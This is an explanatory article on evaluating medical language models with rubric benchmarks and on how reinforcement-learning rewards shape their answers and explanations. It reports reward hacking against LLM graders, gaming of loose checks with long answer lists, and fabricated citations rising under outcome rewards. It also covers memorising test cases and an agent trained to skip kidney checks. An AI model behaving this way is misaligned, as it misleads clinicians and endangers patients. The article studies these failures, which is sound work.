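score = points for the criteria met ÷ points available

Suppose the invented 82-year-old now takes apixaban. He fell and hit his head yesterday, and today he has a headache and is drowsy and confused. Apixaban raises the risk of bleeding inside the skull, which can kill within hours. His doctor asks two systems what to do.

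| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send him to hospital now for a CT scan of the head | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Warn that apixaban makes bleeding inside the skull more likely | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Find out when he took his last dose | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Consider other causes of confusion, such as infection | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Look for the cause of the fall, including low blood pressure on standing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
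| Avoid ibuprofen and similar painkillers | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Check the home for loose rugs and poor lighting | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Explain the plan clearly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 30 (75%) | 22 (55%) |

Response A scores 20 points higher, yet a doctor who relied on it could leave the man at home with a bleed. This scoring is called compensatory because points for rugs and lighting can make up for the missing scan.

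Capping the score of any response that misses a critical item prevents that. With a cap of 40%, Response A drops to 40% and Response B ranks higher. Jiang and colleagues recommend such caps for safety-critical omissions.

Even with a cap, a benchmark-wide average can hide critical misses. If a system scores 80% on 95 cases and makes an error like Response A's on the other five, its mean is 79.8% without the cap and 78% with it. A hospital would learn more from the number of critical misses, five in 100 cases, than from either mean.

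Some benchmarks do not let a strong result on one measure offset a weak result on another. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which a system works through 100 cases in a simulated electronic record. A run succeeds only if it passes both the automatic checks on the record and the rubric for reasoning and documentation.

### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is the best-known medical rubric benchmark. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following. Points earned on some criteria can make up for failures on others, though harmful content can lose points.

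At launch the best model scored 0.60 overall and 0.32 on the 1,000 hardest conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average, and that areas including emergencies and requests for missing context were unreliable.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and concentrates on questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties. The standard score is adjusted for length, because a long response can earn points just by mentioning more things.

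In the table below, the launch scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The September scores come from Vellum, a software vendor that republished OpenAI's comparison when GPT-6 Astra came out.

| Responder | Score out of 100 | Published with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
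| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (GPT-5.4) | 59.0 | The benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | The benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | The benchmark |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | The benchmark |
| Physicians | 43.7 | The benchmark |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | The benchmark |

The top score may be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on 22 September the company revised the model's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

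Score differences of a few points between models mean little unless the same people ran the test in the same way. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the clinician sends a second message that refines the question. *MDIA* found that OpenAI's reference code passed only the last message to the model, which removed context that the rubric assumed. It also points to a conflict of interest, since the company that publishes the benchmark sells some of the models tested on it.

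GPT-5.4 scored about 11 points higher when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The Decoder questions how much of this gain came from the product and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. Either way, a hospital should ask for the score of the product it would install, because the underlying model's score could be quite different.

### Omission as against fabrication

Several benchmarks suggest that models fail more often by leaving something out than by fabricating facts, although fabrication gets most of the public attention. The strongest clinical evidence comes from *First, do NOHARM* by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), who extended the work in 2026. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and changed details to protect the patients. Eight LLMs suggested good and bad actions for each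 case, and the researchers condensed the suggestions into 4,249 options.

Three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. The doctor should take actions rated 7 or higher, so leaving one out is an error of omission. The doctor should avoid actions rated 3 or lower, so recommending one is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the potential harm as severe.

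Across 20 LLMs and four clinical products that search medical sources, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical products had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors.

Advising the doctor to do nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, so an omission could count as severe only in those cases. If four fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, it missed a vital action in roughly half of the cases that had one. The overall figure of 24.6% understates this because it includes the cases where no omission could be severe.

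Errors of commission were rarer but could be just as dangerous. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs.

NOHARM accounts for importance with steep weights instead of a cap. Mild, moderate and severe items count 1, 8 and 24. Recall is the share of appropriate actions that a response includes. Suppose a case calls for one action of severe importance, two of moderate and four of mild. A response that misses only the severe one includes six of the seven actions, or 86%, but its weighted recall is (2 × 8 + 4 × 1) ÷ 44 = 45%. Precision is the share of a response's recommendations that are appropriate, and nearly every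 model did better on precision than on recall.

The omission figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Wu and colleagues say their automatic judge was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the response only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as the frequency of harm in real care.

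*Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on a healthcare model built from the open model Kimi-K2.6, reports the same pattern on HealthBench. The base model lost points mostly by omitting required content and rarely through penalties. One round of further training raised its HealthBench Professional score from 0.503 to 0.601, but some cases got worse, with scores falling by 0.252. The developers discarded that round despite the better average.

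Omissions can also cluster in one kind of question. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm caused by omissions on a scale of 0 to 4 in 60 scenarios. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several emergencies, but it scored 4 in one scenario about harm reduction, where five other models scored 1 or 2. Many of these scores rest on a single response, so individual results may be unstable.

Jiang and colleagues cite GAMUT, a general, non-medical benchmark in which omission accounted for about two thirds of failures in the weakest models and just over a quarter in the strongest. They also discuss MedR-Bench, which compares a model's written reasoning with reference reasoning from published case reports. It has 1,453 cases, 957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment. Models usually wrote accurate steps but sometimes omitted critical ones.

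### Whether models miss the most important items

Ismail and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases with conflicting evidence. Their rubrics had 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical).

| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini met | GPT met | Claude met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
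| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% |

The table supports the conclusion that the models handled easy matters such as layout well and did poorly on clinical content of every weight. Ismail and colleagues go further and call the results an inversion of clinical priority, because the models met most of the trivial criteria but only a minority of the critical ones. However, only ten criteria were trivial, and there is no clear trend between weights 3 and 5, which cover 94% of the criteria.

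In one case, a blood marker of heart strain fell from 1,240 to 680 in a patient admitted with heart failure. This was evidence that fluid overload was no longer the main problem, but all three models kept the admission diagnosis. In another case, none of the models connected the patient's kidney injury with a combination of three drugs.

Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model, and 33 of those came from a single case, a woman with twins, asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The clinicians wanted the models to weigh the benefits of the drug labetalol against its risk in asthma, but the models ruled it out. Without that case, the share of critical criteria that every model missed drops from 51% to 31%. The researchers also kept a case only if the three models averaged below 0.60 on it, so the absolute scores don't show how well the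 models handle ordinary questions.

### Dangerous answers that appear in only some runs

A model can answer the same question safely one day and dangerously another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, measured this with 54 difficult emergency cases from a Beijing hospital. They gave each case to six models three times, at least a day apart, and two emergency physicians scored the diagnosis, next steps and treatment from 1 to 5. A response counted as dangerous if its average score in any of these three areas was 2 or lower.

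| Model | Mean score out of 15 | Dangerous responses | Cases with at least one dangerous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.89 | 1.9% | 3 of 54 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.80 | 1.2% | 2 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.12 | 3.1% | 5 of 54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.90 | 7.4% | 12 of 54 |
| Grok 4 | 12.65 | 6.8% | 7 of 54 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.53 | 6.8% | 5 of 54 |

GPT-5.1 had a clearly higher mean score than DeepSeek V3.1 but about the same rate of dangerous responses. GPT-5.1's 12 dangerous responses came from 12 different cases, each of which it handled safely on the other two runs. A tester who ran every case once would probably have seen about four of them.

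Of the 34 case-model pairs with any dangerous response, 31 were dangerous in only one or two of the three runs. Each model gave only 2 to 12 dangerous responses, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The finding that a model can respond dangerously to a case in one run but not in another is much firmer, and it is a good reason to repeat every safety-critical case several times.

### Premature closure

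Doctors normally begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and narrow it as test results come in. Premature closure is settling on one diagnosis while others are still plausible.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case was revealed in stages. The models did best at the final diagnosis, when most of the information was available. On the differential diagnosis, they often failed more than 80% of questions. The researchers conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep other possibilities open.

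The 80% figure depends on a strict scoring rule. A response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that named seven of eight plausible conditions failed just like a model that named one. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, presumably because that measure gives credit for partly correct lists. The results are strong evidence that the lists were incomplete or contained errors, but weaker evidence that models had committed to one diagnosis. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings switched off, so the same models might do better in normal use.

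To penalise uneven performance, Rao and colleagues plotted the scores for five stages of care on a five-sided chart and measured the area inside. For stage scores s₁ to s₅, this works out as

area score = (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + s₄s₅ + s₅s₁) ÷ 5

A model that scores 0.9 on four stages and 0.5 on the fifth has an average of 0.82 but an area score of 0.67. Grok 4 had the highest area score, 0.78. Area scores vary more between models than accuracy does, but the two measures rank the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.98), so the area score adds little for a buyer comparing products.

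### Measured overconfidence

The script concordance test, developed for medical trainees, measures how people revise a belief. For example, the candidate is told that a doctor suspects a urinary infection in a confused elderly man, and then that the man hit his head yesterday. The candidate rates how the new fact changes the likelihood of infection, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). The score depends on how well the candidate's ratings match those of an expert panel.

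McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such items from ten international datasets to ten models, and compared the models' performance with that of students, residents and senior physicians. Jiang and colleagues report that even models optimised for reasoning did much worse on this test than on multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely chose 0, which suggests that they overreact to new facts, including facts that experts consider irrelevant. This measures overconfidence only indirectly, because nobody asked the models for probabilities and compared those with how often they were right. Some of the extreme ratings could reflect how a model uses a five-point scale.

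Overconfidence also appears when models rewrite clinical text. In another study that Jiang and colleagues review, Du and colleagues labelled more than 9,000 statements in 1,200 clinical documents by level of certainty. Models kept the original level in fewer than half of cases. They turned "possible" findings into definite ones, and sometimes made definite findings vague. If a radiologist writes "possible clot" and a summary says "clot", a decision support system that reads the summary will treat an unconfirmed clot as confirmed.

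Brodeur and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Science* in 2026. They compared an advanced model with several hundred physicians in five experiments on diagnosis, the presentation of reasoning, triage, probability and management. They also studied second opinions in a real emergency department. The model matched or exceeded the physicians on triage and on reasoning under uncertainty, but it worked only from text, without seeing or examining the patient.

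The two sets of findings are compatible because Rao and colleagues compared models with an answer key, while Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with doctors, who also leave out diagnoses and misjudge probabilities. A model can be better than a typical doctor and still omit a condition it should have listed. The comparison with doctors is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether the software improves on current care, but the hospital also needs to know which conditions the software tends to miss so that it can design safeguards.

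### How far judges agree

A rubric score also depends on the judge, and doctors often disagree. In ER-Reason, a benchmark based on emergency department notes, physicians gave exactly the same score for the final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time. In MedHELM, a broad set of medical tasks, a panel of LLM judges had an agreement coefficient of 0.47 with clinicians, slightly higher than the 0.43 among clinicians.

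Percentage agreement can flatter a judge, because two judges who mark at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Ismail and colleagues found that three LLM judges agreed with their experts on 92.8% to 94.6% of marks. They did not calculate kappa. The experts marked 38% of criteria as met, and a judge that marked the same share at random would agree with them 0.38² + 0.62² ≈ 53% of the time, which gives an estimated kappa of about 0.85 to 0.89. That is high, but the experts had rechecked any mark that at least two LLM judges disputed, which may have raised agreement.

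Correcting for chance agreement often lowers the score by more than this. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit of 21 LLM judges and about half a million judgements, in which percentage agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points. Some judges were consistent across runs but still strongly favoured responses in a particular position.

NOHARM's judge did well by the stricter standard, with a kappa of 0.80 against physicians, compared with 0.78 between physicians. Wu and colleagues also checked whether judges favour models from their own developer, and found that judges built on Claude and Gemini still ranked OpenAI's models highest.

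Even a good judge will score answers unreliably if the rubric is bad. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that replacing LLM-written criteria with expert ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. Vague criteria are a particular problem because, as *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes, judges interpret them differently or fall back on their overall impression. For example, "mentions safety advice" leaves much more to interpretation than "tells the doctor to arrange a head scan today".

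A response can address every checklist item and still get many of them wrong, so Jiang and colleagues want separate scores for completeness and correctness. In ExpertLongBench, a benchmark of expert writing in nine fields including medicine, models addressed more than two thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 33.4%.

### Exam questions, real cases and leaked tests

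High exam scores are poor evidence of performance on real cases. Alaa and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that a leading model's correctness on exam items only weakly predicted its correctness on real clinical cases, and that the ranking of models could reverse. The gap can appear even within one exam. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, found that ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on matching questions, but that the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician on case vignettes.

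Real records have gaps, contradictions and irrelevant information. Hager and colleagues tested models on 2,400 real patient cases and found weaknesses in diagnosing, following guidelines and interpreting laboratory results, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. The amount and order of the information also affected the results. In NOHARM, every model did worse when the researchers changed details that specialists had judged irrelevant to the advice.

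Contamination is a further problem, because a high score may show only that a model memorised test questions and answers that were in its training data. Rao and colleagues used cases that are on a public website, so the models may have seen the answers. Liu and colleagues chose hospital cases, 53 of which had never appeared online.

Wu and colleagues released 30% of the NOHARM cases and kept 70% private. To simulate cheating, they fine-tuned one model on the public cases and gave another the public answers in its prompt. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed that gap, which is good evidence that they had not memorised the released cases. A hospital can get similar protection by writing a few dozen cases of its own and never sending the answers to a vendor.

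### Why a high reasoning score leaves faithfulness open

Several of these benchmarks give points for written reasoning. MedR-Bench compares it with reasoning from case reports, and Ismail and colleagues assigned 123 of their 184 criteria to the reasoning category. A high score shows that the text contains the right considerations, but not whether they produced the answer, as with the two identically worded apixaban outputs in the first section.

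More criteria or better judges would not change this, so Jiang and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness with altered cases in a companion study alongside the rubric. MamaBench, a benchmark for maternal and child health, already has 217 suitable pairs of cases. The cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail that changes the correct diagnosis, and the benchmark scores whether the model's diagnosis changes accordingly. A tester could also have a judge mark whether each explanation cites the altered detail, which would catch a model that changes its diagnosis but gives the same reasons.

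## Training experiments that reward answers, reasoning steps or cited evidence

Most medical reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's own responses and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score can depend on the final answer, on the reasoning steps before it, or on whether the cited sources support the claims. Several experiments in 2026 changed what the score was based on and kept most of the training the same, so their results show how each kind of reward affects the explanations that clinicians would read.

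### Learning from a group of responses

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, often eight, with some random variation.
2. A scoring program gives each response a reward.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own reward. The difference is the response's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

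Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fleming-R1*, write the third step as

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the reward for response i and r̄ is the group average. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If five of eight responses earn 1 and three earn 0, the average is 0.625, so the advantage is +0.375 for each of the five and −0.625 for each of the three.

The model learns nothing from the rewards when every response in a group scores the same. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G responses is

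pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model answers a dosing question correctly one time in twenty, about two thirds of its groups of eight responses will be entirely wrong and provide no training signal. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics. Every response from a 7-billion-parameter model was wrong on 42% of the problems in one set before training, and still on 39% after one pass through the data.

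### The same dose under two rewards

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives standard formulas for the two main kinds of reward. In simplified notation:

Outcome reward = 1 if the checker accepts the final answer, otherwise 0

Process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ to r_T are the scores for the T reasoning steps. Summing the scores encourages a model to write more steps, so some developers average them instead. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback can produce overly long reasoning if nothing constrains the whole response.

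Suppose that a developer trains a model on the invented 82-year-old, this time with his creatinine in the record. The correct dose of apixaban is 2.5 mg. The process grader checks whether the response uses his age, uses his creatinine and states the two-out-of-three rule correctly, then averages the three marks. The model produces four responses:

| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage, outcome only | Process reward | Advantage, both rewards added |
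|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg: the rule needs two criteria and he meets only the age one | 0 | −0.75 | 0.67 | −0.75 |
| 2.5 mg: he is over 80 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| 2.5 mg: cites age and creatinine but misstates the rule | 1 | +0.25 | 0.67 | +0.25 |
| 2.5 mg: cites both criteria and the correct rule | 1 | +0.25 | 1.00 | +0.58 |

The last three responses all receive the full outcome reward, so training makes each of them more likely. One has an incomplete rationale that would halve the dose for an 82-year-old with healthy kidneys and normal weight, and another relies on a rule that is not in the US label. Adding the process reward makes the incomplete rationale less likely and the correct one more likely. The response with the misstated rule still becomes more likely, because the credit for the right dose outweighs the credit lost on one step.

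Fleming-R1 is a medical model trained with an outcome reward and built in 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Its developers rewarded only a correct answer in the required format, leaving out other factors such as length to give the model fewer ways to game the score. They report that the smaller version beat models about ten times its size on key medical tests and that the larger one performed nearly as well as GPT-4o.

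Before this stage, Fleming-R1 learned from reasoning examples written by a larger model. The developers gave that model each question with its correct answer and asked for a chain of thought connecting the two. The examples may be medically sound, but they were written to justify a known answer, and the later reward did not check the content of the reasoning.

### Better answers with worse citations

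Rewarding a model for correct answers can improve its answers but make its explanations less reliable. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to answer medical exam questions after searching guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts. The model had to list its supporting claims with numbered citations before giving an answer. The researchers first trained it on 38,000 worked examples screened for correct answers and supported claims, then trained it by GRPO on another 12,000 questions, using different rewards.

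The two main measures of the explanations were fabrication rate and evidence completeness. The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or whose cited passages do not support them, so a true statement without a citation counts as fabricated. Evidence completeness is an F1 score (precision and recall combined) that compares the model's claims with lists that three physicians prepared for 800 questions.

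| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Worked examples, then outcome reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Worked examples, then reward for answers and supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

The outcome reward raised accuracy by five percentage points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. A 14-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with a fabrication rate of 30.5% under the outcome reward and 4.3% under the combined reward. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and two physicians who checked 300 of them agreed with its judgments 91% of the time.

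One question concerns a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and a previous heart attack. The model trained on outcomes correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It gave as one reason that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a large trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model had retrieved a guideline but did not look up the trial. The response earned the full outcome reward, although a doctor who trusted its rationale would overestimate this benefit nearly threefold.

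#### Making the credit conditional

The combined reward withholds credit for a correct answer unless every claim has support:

R = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × support + smaller terms

A separate, smaller model estimates how strongly the cited passages support each claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and support is the average score. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and support is −0.5. Leaving aside the smaller terms, a correct answer whose claims average 0.9 earns 1 + 0.45 = 1.45, while a correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. The response with the misstated apixaban rule should also earn −0.25 if it cited the US label for that rule.

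Without the gate, a model can offset an unsupported claim with a correct answer. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate and kept the rest of the reward, the fabrication rate rose to 12.8%. When they removed the support term as well, it reached 28.5%. Accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.1% throughout, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice the rise in fabrication.

They also varied the weight on the support term. At a weight of 0, they switched off the gate too.

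| Weight on support | Accuracy | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.56% | 58.7 |
| 0.1 | 74.70% | 65.3 |
| 0.2 | 74.85% | 72.4 |
| 0.5 | 75.12% | 82.6 |
| 0.8 | 74.68% | 85.5 |
| 1.0 | 74.05% | 86.2 |

Evidence completeness rose at every step, while accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.5. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy at high weights to hedging, presumably because cautious claims are easier to support, but the comparison doesn't include a count of hedged answers. Accuracy varied by only about one percentage point across the table, and repeated training runs at the chosen weight had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, so the gain in evidence completeness is much better established than the accuracy peak.

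#### Whether the evidence affected the answer

The fabrication rate and evidence completeness measure agreement with evidence, but not whether the cited passages influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce only support from evidence. In their one causal test, they replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions. The model trained on outcomes still answered 69.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the model trained with the combined reward. This suggests the first model relied more on memory and the second more on the retrieved passages.

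The paper reports losses of 5 and 17 percentage points. These figures are approximate, because the starting accuracies match the averages over the full exam sets and are not possible scores on the 800 test questions. But the two scores after replacement are directly comparable.

This only partly tests faithfulness, because it shows that the answers depend on the retrieved passages as a whole but not that any particular cited claim contributed. Dependence on evidence can also be a drawback when a search fails. When the search returned only a message that it had found nothing, the model trained on outcomes scored 67.8% and the other 54.6%. A hospital that installed the lower-scoring model would need a safeguard for failed searches, such as withholding the recommendation.

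### Rewarding individual steps

In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for how it searched for and used evidence. They worked with clinicians to write criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. After they merged overlapping criteria and dropped uninformative ones, 15 of the original 26 remained. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, marked each criterion as met or not met.

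The experiment compared three rewards on versions of the open model Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The first was an outcome reward. The second added an episode-level process reward, meaning a single process signal for the whole response. The third added a step-level reward, which scores each step only on the criteria relevant to it and compares it with steps taken in similar situations:

advantage of a step = outcome advantage of the whole response + 0.05 × process advantage of that step

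If a model searches well but misreads what it finds, an episode-level score penalises the search along with the misreading. A step-level score can reward the search and penalise only the misreading.

The table gives average accuracy on seven medical test sets. The last two columns are for models that were first trained on worked examples from DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B, examples first | 4B, examples first |
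|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Outcome | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
| Outcome and episode-level process | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Outcome and step-level process | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Without worked examples, the step-level reward beat the outcome reward by 6.8 and 4.7 points, an average of about 5.8. The paper's introduction gives 10.8, which its results do not support. With worked examples, the advantage fell to 1.1 and 2.1 points. Commercial developers usually include a stage of supervised training, so their gains may be closer to the smaller figures.

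The improvement also varied by task. For the larger model without worked examples, accuracy on clinical calculations, the closest of the seven tasks to dosing, rose from 39.0% under the outcome reward to 56.5% under the step-level reward. On general health questions, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 63.5%.

In FaithMed, "faithful" reasoning means reasoning that meets the judge's criteria. With the step-level reward, the larger model's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, and its score for assessing the decision rose from 9.0 to 19.1. Some improvement was to be expected because training rewarded these same criteria, and both scores remained low. The researchers did not alter the evidence or the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, so the scores do not show whether either one affected the answer. Their comparison of process scores also leaves out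 a model trained with the outcome reward alone, so it is unclear whether that training would have raised or lowered those scores.

One of the paper's examples shows how better use of evidence can change treatment. For a 12-year-old with leprosy and four skin lesions, the retrieved guidance recommends two drugs because there are so few lesions. The untrained model chose the three-drug regimen for more extensive disease, on the grounds that a stronger treatment was better. The trained model used the number of lesions to choose the regimen.

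### Agents that decide what to ask

In those experiments, the question contained all the facts about the patient. A system used in a clinic may first have to gather missing information. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma on three simulated tasks: reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and adjusting the intensity of anticoagulant treatment. In each task, the model could ask about individual findings, such as declining kidney function, before choosing an action.

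The outcome reward was

R = value of the chosen action − 0.03 × number of questions

An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earned 0.81. The dense reward, a form of process reward, added credit for each answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The researchers built the simulator and knew all its probabilities, so they could calculate this credit exactly without an LLM judge. They evaluated every model with the plain outcome reward.

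In the pain task, the best possible strategy was to ask about four questions per case. The untrained model asked 2.5, the model trained on outcomes 1.8 and the one trained with the dense reward 2.1. The average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285 with outcome training and to 0.313 with the dense reward. In one simulated abdominal emergency, the best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment. A model trained on outcomes most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without that treatment.

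The dense reward helped most with patients of moderate severity. In 67% of these cases, at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible reward, compared with 38% under the outcome reward. These figures are averages over three training runs and 35 cases. The test set had only two high-risk patients, too few to show whether either method is safer in emergencies.

The anticoagulant task shows how much depends on the size of the credit. The best strategy there asked about 2.8 questions.

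| Training | Questions per case | Decisions after one question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 |
| Outcome reward | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| Dense reward, weight 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| Dense reward, weight 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

The outcome reward halved the number of questions and slightly raised the average reward. A moderate dense reward kept the number of questions close to the best strategy's, while a larger one led to too many questions. Neither dense reward in the table improved the average reward, partly because asking questions was worth little in this task, where even the best strategy beat the best fixed treatment by only 0.075.

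In the repeat-prescription task, the dense reward did not prevent the problem. After learning from worked examples, the model asked 2.8 questions per case. Further training cut this to 1.3 with the outcome reward and 1.6 with the dense one. The average reward rose, but for the seven high-risk patients it fell from 0.195 to 0.032 and 0.043, respectively. A system trained this way could approve prescriptions more quickly because it has stopped checking kidney function.

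These results come from small models, artificial patients and, outside the pain task, single training runs. The study measures which facts a model requests and does not examine the model's explanations, so it does not test faithfulness. It is mainly relevant to completeness, because a model that never requests the creatinine result cannot take it into account.

### The case for checking only the answer

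When the check is sound, a model trained with an outcome reward can raise its score only by getting more answers right. The checks are also easy to run, and training with them improves accuracy. The outcome reward added 5 points to MedAgent-R1's accuracy after training on worked examples, and 2.4 and 4.0 points for the two FaithMed models trained without such examples.

*VeriGate* supports giving the outcome check priority over step scores. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a mathematics model directly on combined step scores, those scores rose but the model did not get more answers right. The step grader was reasonably accurate on easier problems but gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder ones. The researchers therefore used the outcome check whenever a group of answers contained both right and wrong ones, and the step grader only when every answer was wrong. Accuracy improved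 by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

Sound checks are harder to find in medicine. Software can verify a dose that follows from a written rule, but no simple program can tell whether a plan is the best one for an elderly patient with new confusion. Exam questions are easy to mark, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time and will then earn full credit for whatever reasoning it wrote.

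A loose check also invites gaming. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that learned to produce long lists when the reward was for ranked lists of answers. The researchers responded by multiplying the reward by

max(0, 1 − λ × (L − 1))

where L is the number of items and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a five-item list keeps 60% of its reward. The choice of λ matters clinically because a heavy penalty could encourage premature closure.

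### When the grader is wrong

Process rewards usually depend on another language model to judge the text, and that model makes mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

When a model is trained on a judge's scores, part of the increase in its score can come from text that appeals to the judge's biases without being any better.

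The best medical evidence on reward hacking comes from experiments that graded whole responses against rubrics. It is also relevant to step-level rewards such as FaithMed's, which rely on the same kind of grader. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

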